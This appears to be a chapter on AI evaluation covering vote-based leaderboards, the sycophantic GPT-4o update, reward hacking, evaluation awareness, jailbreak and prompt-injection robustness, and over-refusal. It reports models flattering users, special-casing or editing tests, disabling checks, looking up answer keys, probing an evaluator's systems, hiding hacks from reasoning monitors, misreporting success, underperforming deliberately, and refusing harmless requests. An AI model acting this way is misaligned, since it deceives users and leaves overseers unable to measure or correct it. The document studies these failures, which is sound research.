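A request for help with a difficult letter has no stored answer to compare with the model's. Developers can instead ask people which of two replies they prefer. Chatbot Arena, a public website, built an influential leaderboard this way. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for one of them. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A, leaving ties aside, is

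$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model is expected to win 50% of votes against a model with an equal rating, and 64% against one rated 100 points lower. Artificial Analysis also uses blind pairwise votes to rate models that build interactive 3D scenes.

Votes have some advantages over a fixed set of questions, because visitors keep bringing new requests and can judge qualities such as tone that an exact-match grader would ignore. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice when a reply is wrong. They can easily see whether it is friendly, sounds confident and takes their side. If enough of them vote for those qualities, a model can raise its rating without becoming more accurate or giving better advice.

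Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules also gave some companies an advantage. A few developers could test many versions of a model privately and choose which results to publish. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%. In their experiments, training on Arena data improved results on similar requests by up to 112% in relative terms.

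Luck inflates the highest of 27 ratings, just as it inflates the top score among 20 checkpoints. If the versions were equally good and each rating had an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena's team disputed several of the paper's statistics and its simulation of the leaderboard. The team said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and that a company that chooses to submit fewer versions isn't being treated unfairly. It also objected that the 112% came from a separate automated benchmark, not from visitors' votes.

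Further votes on the released model would gradually remove the 20 points of luck, so the reply is partly right, but they would not remove an advantage that comes from voters' tastes. If one of the 27 versions flatters people more than the others and they like it, that version will keep winning with new voters and new requests. Private testing then helps a company find the version people prefer, which may not be the most helpful one.

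### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

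OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers the signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

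A small example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user asks about a risky business plan. The main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest reply and 0.8 for the flattering one. If users' ratings have weight w in the total reward, the two replies earn

$$\text{honest: } 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6(1-w) + 0.8w$$

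The honest reply scores higher overall when w is below 0.4. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still gives the honest reply a higher score and the questions are the same.

The measurements OpenAI used to approve the update mostly supported it. Its offline evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat performance generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged, which made it poorly suited to revealing that the model was winning approval in the wrong way.

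None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good scores and satisfied users, and released the update. The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

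This is stronger evidence about cause than the hallucination results, because OpenAI knew what it had changed and the behaviour changed soon afterwards. But the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI offers its explanation as an early assessment, and doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs signal. There is also no theorem like the one for guessing. Rewarding approval produces flattery only if people approve of flattery more than of the alternatives, which will vary with the person and the question.

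OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

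## Models that exploit the grader or recognise the test

GPT-4o won approval through its replies. An agent has more ways to raise its score because it can run programs, edit files and often search the web. The tests that grade it may also be in its working folder. Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader in a way its designers did not intend.

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that reports whether a number is prime, and one of the tests wrongly requires the answer "no" for 7. A model can write a correct function and then add a line that returns "no" for 7, which makes the function wrong but lets it pass every test. The model has written that line for the grader, unlike a model that identifies cows by the grass, which has learned a pattern in the photographs.

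Some writers call both problems reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts the network that used signs of the hospital to detect pneumonia as a case of it. But the two problems need different remedies. More varied photographs would weaken the grass rule, but better benchmark items won't stop a model that can rewrite the tests.

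Adding code for particular test inputs, as in the prime number example, is called special-casing. Models also edit the tests, or change what the program treats as equal so that every comparison succeeds. They look up answers online or in files that the evaluators left behind. If the grader is another AI model, a persuasive explanation can earn credit for bad work.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

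In an ordinary benchmark, a pass obtained by exploiting the tests looks the same as an honest one. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) addressed this by making tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written instructions.

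Each task has two versions. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as a count of 3 where the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both the right answer and a wrong one. The researchers told the agents to prioritise the written description over the tests, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent can therefore pass only by breaking the instructions, so the ideal score is 0%.

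GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug fixes and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. The agents had more tools for the bug fixes, and the researchers suspect that models cheat more in such settings because developers mostly train them with tools.

Small changes to the conflicting tasks had large effects on some models:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
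|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, bug fixes | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, bug fixes | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call a person, bug fixes | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person, bug fixes | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving the agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance but still allowed them to special-case the tests.

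These rates don't measure how often a model would cheat when an honest solution exists. Some of the violations may also come from a habit of trusting tests over descriptions. Many tests in SWE-bench and similar training collections check for behavior that the description doesn't mention, so a model trained on such tasks earns more reward by following the tests.

### Cheating in ordinary evaluations

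METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) covers tasks that have honest solutions. An early version of OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. The research task belonged to a second set, where the agents could see all the scoring code. Seeing the code may have given them the idea of exploiting it and made it easier to do so.

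In one case, o3 had to write a fast program whose output the grader would compare with a known correct answer. Its program found the answer the grader had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time. Ignorance can't explain this behavior, as it could for early reward-hacking programs, which had no notion of what their designers wanted.

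METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each wording. In the results Rogero reprints, o3 planned a hack 80% of the time with the original wording, 80% when told not to cheat, and 70% both when told not to reward hack and when the prompt described the work as helping Alzheimer's research. With so few runs, differences of this size could be due to chance. The strictest instructions in *ImpossibleBench* worked much better on the short problems, perhaps because they gave the model an acceptable way to finish without passing.

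Successful cheating can also be rare. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. On 498 items from SWE-bench Verified, they found two in which o3 had looked up a newer version of the code, and five in which o4-mini had satisfied the tests without a realistic fix. In one of those five, a bug made an internal check fail, and o4-mini switched the check off. CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

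Longer tasks give agents more time to look for a way around the grader. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 projects in *SWE-Marathon*, such as building a compiler, that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They tested 13 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act, with five attempts at each project, for a total of 1,300 runs. They used an AI judge to help give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

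In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an exploit, such as probing the grader or opening a solution file. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the grader. None of those 132 runs earned any credit, so the hacks that the audit found did not inflate the benchmark's scores. The researchers treat their rates as lower bounds because the counts would miss a hack that left no trace. Among the models with the most runs, the share of runs with a submitted bypass ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5.

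If a model cheats often enough, evaluators may be unable to say how capable it is. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
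| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure means assuming that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

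The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in every model it examined. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers security tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that one of them, GPT-5.4, had a cheating-attempt rate of 14.1%. In one test, which was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert.

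More capable models don't consistently cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI found no clear trend and thinks the details of training matter as well as capability. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so the high rates from 2025 and mid-2026 may be out of date for these models.

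### Judges that make mistakes

Most of these counts depend on an AI model that reads the records and flags suspicious behaviour. *ImpossibleBench* can be used to check such judges, because every pass on an impossible task is known to be a violation. Claude judges caught 86% to 89% of the violations on the short problems. On the bug fixes, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case, an agent did what the altered test required and gave a plausible engineering reason, and the judge accepted it. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

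Asking a model whether it cheated is no more reliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works.

A judge's mistakes matter more when its verdicts become rewards. If a judge catches 60% of hacks and training penalises those, the other 40% still get full reward, so training reinforces the hacks the judge misses. A judge can also reward things nobody intended. Rogero recounts how OpenAI used a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality in 2026. The reward model scored replies higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned them more, and OpenAI used some of their replies to train further models, which then did the same.

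### What successful hacking teaches

A hack that earns reward in training should become more common. It is less clear whether the model learns only a trick for one kind of test or a general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards, even against instructions. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. They trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then gave it human instructions that conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

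Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, examined whether learning to reward hack affects a model's other behaviour. According to Rogero, such learning led to much more deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research.

Anthropic also tested remedies. Further training on human preferences removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so anyone testing the model only with ordinary conversations could have concluded that the problem was gone. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, worked better. A model that hacks is then following its instructions, so the reward doesn't also teach it to defy them.

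Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the hacking itself, and researchers don't fully understand why it works. Later work found gaps in it, and Anthropic recommends using it alongside other defences. The study shows that hacking can lead to worse behaviour, but it doesn't show that every model that hacks will sabotage research. METR described the cheating it saw in o3 as relatively benign, because o3 openly explained its methods and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

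A smaller experiment had a similar result to Anthropic's. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* fine-tuned models on examples of hacking that did only minor harm, and their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the models may partly have learned to handle that kind of task rather than become more willing to do harm.

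### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can look for hacking in a model's chain of thought, and could penalise any they find there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

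During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged progress by the words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

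Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. This was only one small run, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) METR recommends using a monitor to find hacks and then fixing the grader, instead of punishing the model for being caught. This is harder, but it removes the reward for the hack without rewarding the model for hiding it.

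### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. Sometimes this leads directly to cheating. Rogero recounts that when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a benchmark of difficult web searches, the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was and looked for the answer key online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and 16 failed ones.

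Awareness can also make a score misleading when the model leaves the grader alone. Suppose it recognises a test with probability q. It misbehaves at a rate a when it thinks it is being tested and at a rate b when it thinks the situation is real. The test will measure

$$r = qa + (1-q)b$$

If a model recognises 80% of test cases as tests, and shows a behaviour in 1% of those cases and 10% of the rest, the measured rate is 2.8%. In real use the rate will be 10%, as long as the model never mistakes real use for a test.

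The main reply to this worry is that a model may recognise a test and still answer honestly. If a equals b in the formula, the test gives the right answer however often the model recognises it. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario given to the model, and notes that this reasoning causes no harm in itself.

The two rates can also differ in the opposite direction. PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind*, a news summary, describes a study in which Gemini's rate of unethical actions sometimes rose when the model took the scenario for a game or a simulation without consequences. Here a is greater than b, so a test would make the model look worse than it is in real use. METR acknowledges that this might also explain some of the cheating in coding evaluations. It tried to raise the stakes with its Alzheimer's prompt, but thought the model could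 probably tell that the example was contrived.

To find q, developers usually count how often the model says in its reasoning that it may be in a test. This is only a proxy for how often it recognises one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. OpenAI acknowledges both possibilities in the model's system card, the safety report published with it, and the count can't show which is correct.

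A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could also deliberately do badly on it. The assessment of misuse risks in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell such a model from one that had improved.

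Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier model and has the new model write the replies. Transformer reports that on coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.25% of cases did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This rate was well above GPT-5.5's. Replaying old conversations can miss problems that arise only in situations that never came up with the earlier model.

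Researchers can also examine how models behave outside tests. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for agents that lied about whether a task had succeeded or weakened the processes for checking their work. Both behaviours were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

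## Robustness: fixed test items against variation and attack

Even without any cheating, a model's test score is an average over a fixed list of items, and it can hide weaknesses. Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 old invoices and the model reads 970 correctly. That 97% score doesn't show whether the model would still read the invoices correctly if a supplier moved the date or changed the typeface, or what would happen if a supplier worded an invoice so as to be overpaid.

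Let g be 1 if the model is right on an input and 0 if it is wrong. V(x) is the set of harmless variants of an item x, including x itself, and A(x) is the larger set of everything an attacker could turn it into. The company is then interested in three numbers:

$$\text{average: } \mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\big] \qquad \text{variation: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{v \in V(x)} g(v)\Big] \qquad \text{attack: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a \in A(x)} g(a)\Big]$$

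The numbers can only stay the same or fall from left to right. An evaluator can write and test some harmless variants, but nobody can list everything an attacker might try. A test of attacks therefore overstates robustness unless it includes the attacks that work.

### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured variation with 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, wording or layout but keep the same kind of task and about the same difficulty. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

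If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of its answers, picked at random, are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

If four of a question's six answers are drawn at random, the chance that all four are correct is 1 when all six are correct, but only 1/3 when five are. Multiplying these chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. The top five models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

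Requiring 16 correct answers lowers any imperfect score, so the drop needs a comparison. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right in 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, because its mistakes mostly fell on the same few questions. Asking it the same question four times instead of once lowered its score only from 97.8% to 97.5%. For this model, changing a question is a better way to find mistakes than repeating it.

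When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family of four variants, it usually had trouble with only one of them. A missing ability would be more likely to cause trouble with all four. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three combined. This supports the premise that errors are systematic, since someone who found that variant could expect most models on the market to fail it.

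About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This shortcut works on any test that uses the usual riddles. These percentages are approximate because an AI judge assigned the causes.

The error rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group failed it, although 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after they had finished collecting questions. The comparison with people is also weaker than the title suggests. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, which is below the top models' scores. Nobody asked them to answer all four versions repeatedly, and many people might also fail to get 16 out of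 16.

### Known attacks and new ones

Harmless variants hit a model's weak points only by chance, but an attacker looks for them. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction an outsider hides in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one such email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

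Evaluators often test a model's resistance to attack by running a fixed list of known attacks and counting how many succeed. These attacks worked on earlier models, and developers who can see them, as is often the case, can train a model to resist them or build a filter that recognises them. The score will then improve whether or not the model resists any other attacks. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works.

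Researchers learned this first with image models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount that leading conferences regularly published defences against adversarial examples, which other researchers then broke with variants of simple, known attacks. They argue that researchers working on language models have largely forgotten this lesson. When they retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. Two defences against prompt injection let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

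Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their results show that the defences can be broken, but not how often real attackers would break them. Tests in 2026 have also found weaknesses in complete models. In a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and some attempts succeeded against every model (Dziemian, 2026). In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that the ranking of models differed between attacks spread over a whole conversation and attacks in a single message.

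Gray Swan also turned successful attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark. According to Anthropic, models targeted in a competition typically do worse on the benchmark because people tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its comparison, which makes the comparison fairer but means that the remaining models are tested with attacks developed against other models.

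### What two per cent adds up to

Most attackers can try more than once. If an attack works with probability p and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, this comes to about 87%. A report that gives only the 2% could make a model look safe to a company whose attackers can keep trying.

But the same 2% could also mean something else. If one target in 50 always gives way and the other 49 never do, a single attempt on a random target still succeeds 2% of the time, and so do a hundred attempts. Real targets fall somewhere between these extremes. When p varies from one target to another,

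$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] \le 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k$$

so the calculation for independent attempts gives the highest possible figure. Evaluators have to measure the actual one by making repeated attempts.

Anthropic has published such measurements of prompt injection for several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, and the others come from the Fable 5.1 system card. The last column is calculated from the success rate for one attempt.

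| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed list | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive attacker, coding | 2.7% | 67.5% in 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, adaptive attacker, coding | 0.3% | 17.5% in 200 | 45% |

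The measured figures are far above the single-attempt rates, but they are all lower than they would be if attempts were independent, so some scenarios resist attack much better than others. Results also depend on the agent's task. In a coding test, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that success grows slowly, at a polynomial rate, with the number of attempts when there is no injected attack, and exponentially when the attacker adds one. The inequality above suggests how both patterns can arise. If many targets have a p close to zero, the share still unbroken shrinks slowly, but if an attack gives every target a p well above zero, that share shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each attempt.

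The relevant column depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to get into one particular company can keep trying, though each attempt adds to the risk of detection. Someone who sends the same email to a million people needs only one attempt per person, because a 0.3% success rate would still produce 3,000 victims.

All these figures also depend on how strong the attacker is. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its automated attacker and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios against the same two models, neither of which had been retrained. Its success rate per attempt rose from 2.7% to 90.9% against Opus 5 and from 9.3% to 56.9% against Fable 5.1, so Opus 5 went from the more robust of the two to the less robust.

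Anthropic considers this test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. The figures for Fable 5.1 are also weak evidence about that model, because a filter for risky cybersecurity requests sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from the older model's responses, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 56.9% figure describes the product as people would use it, with the filter but without Anthropic's additional protection against prompt injection, which reduced the figure to 12.8%.

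In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the leading companies' safety documents and found that only Anthropic's gave results by number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google had published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

A long run of failed attacks is some evidence of safety. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than 0.05% of the time. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attack. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) warns that 6,000 failed attempts on one AI assistant don't guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach, and he advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

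### How much of this comes from benchmarks

The five-premise argument suggests that models can be manipulated because of what their developers scored. Some weaknesses fit this explanation well. Image models use non-robust features because those features raise test accuracy, and training on users' approval made it easier for users to get GPT-4o to agree with them. The models that gave the textbook answer to an altered riddle had probably learned it from many copies of the original, so the training text may have contributed as much as any benchmark.

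Prompt injection has another cause. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text. A well-designed database program can accept a customer's name through a channel separate from its commands, so it never treats the name as a command. A language model has to work out from the text which instructions it should follow. It can't ignore every instruction in a document, because a user may ask it to do what an email from their landlord says.

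Better scoring can train a model to make this judgement more reliably, but it doesn't create a separate channel. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, attack success rose from 1% to over 95% against two defences that tried to make the user's task stand out. One marked trusted text, and the other repeated the user's request after the outside material. Attackers could still make their own instructions look like part of the task.

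Jailbreaks also exploit a difficulty in the task itself. A security engineer and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock, and the model usually can't check who is asking. Even with a perfect benchmark, the model would sometimes have to decide without enough information.

Training can also make models harder to manipulate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol after new training aimed at robustness, and Willison thinks training against prompt injection has made those attacks much harder. The apparent success of this training suggests that optimising for a score doesn't always make models easier to manipulate. The more common problem seems to be that scores omit attacks, so removing a weakness doesn't improve the score, whatever caused the weakness.

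Successive models differ in many ways, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same agent tasks, penalize only one for obeying injected instructions, and then expose both to the same adaptive attacker. The claim that benchmark-driven training makes models manipulable is well supported for particular weaknesses, such as reliance on non-robust features, but it remains unproven as a general rule until someone runs such a test.

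Developers also add protection outside the model. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios without safeguards. None succeeded when one filter checked incoming material and another checked the agent's actions. But Anthropic had generated these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so this result covers only a fixed set of attacks.

### Refusing harmless requests

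If a safety test contains only harmful requests and counts refusals, a model that refuses everything gets full marks. Training to improve the score on such a test can therefore make a model refuse harmless requests too.

The incentive resembles the one that rewards guessing. Let q be the chance that a request is harmful, H the cost of helping with a harmful request and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when

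$$q > \frac{R}{R+H}$$

If helping with a harmful request is 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse when the probability that a request is harmful is above 5%. A test that counts only refusals gives no penalty for refusing harmless requests, so the threshold drops to zero and the model should refuse whenever it has the slightest doubt. It would then be safer to refuse a history teacher's question about how a poison gas attack unfolded.

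Anthropic therefore tests both kinds of request. Its results for Claude models with and without the standing instructions used in its chat app show the trade-off:

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, without → with | Harmless requests refused, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
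| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

With the instructions, all four models handled harmful requests more safely but refused more harmless ones. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects are harmful, the instructions reduce Fable 5.1's unsafe replies from about 53 to 5 and increase its refusals of harmless requests from none to about 337. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff for requests about weapons, but perhaps not for questions about medicines. A test that counts only refusals of harmful requests would not show the increase in refusals of harmless ones.

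The trade-off can also appear between versions of a model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more requests that it should accept. These results don't show that one-sided scoring caused the change, and Anthropic was measuring both kinds of error.

Some refusals come from separate filters that Anthropic uses in its products, not from the model's own training. The table leaves these filters out, so users may still have harmless requests blocked despite the 0% for Fable 5.1. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how such filters disrupted independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The filters screened prompts for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and evaluators using the API got a refusal whenever a filter flagged a prompt. The resulting scores reflected both the model's ability and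 how often the filters blocked prompts.

Refusals affected *Humanity's First Exam* too, although its questions are about everyday things such as coffee mugs. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or had its response blocked on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its score for answering a question correctly on all 16 attempts by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures because a model shouldn't refuse harmless, basic tasks.

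Safety scores can also hide how a model avoids doing harm. The security company Reco found in its own tests that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 usually explained what looked suspicious, which would help a user who didn't know an email contained hidden instructions.

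## Why rankings can hold when scores do not, and how tests are renewed

Contamination, shortcuts and lax graders can all inflate a benchmark score. This may not matter to a researcher choosing between two methods, who only needs to know which one scores higher. Hardt defends benchmarks on this basis. Accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models often does. Hardt therefore regards rankings, not scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

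The success of benchmarks needs explaining, because machine learning researchers ignored the theory behind them. Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but researchers put them on the internet, where developers downloaded them millions of times and competed to improve their scores.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose model i's score is

$$S_i = T_i + c + d_i$$

where c is the error that all models share, for example because the test items are easier than real cases, and $d_i$ is the error peculiar to model i. The difference between two models is then

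$$S_i - S_j = (T_i - T_j) + (d_i - d_j)$$

An error that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, however large it is. If model A handles 64% of real cases and model B 60%, an easy test that adds 10 points to both gives 74 and 70, which preserves their order. But if B's developer has also trained it on similar questions, adding another 8 points, B scores 78 and ranks first. The closer two models are in ability, the less of this training it takes to reverse their order.

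### Two famous test sets, rebuilt

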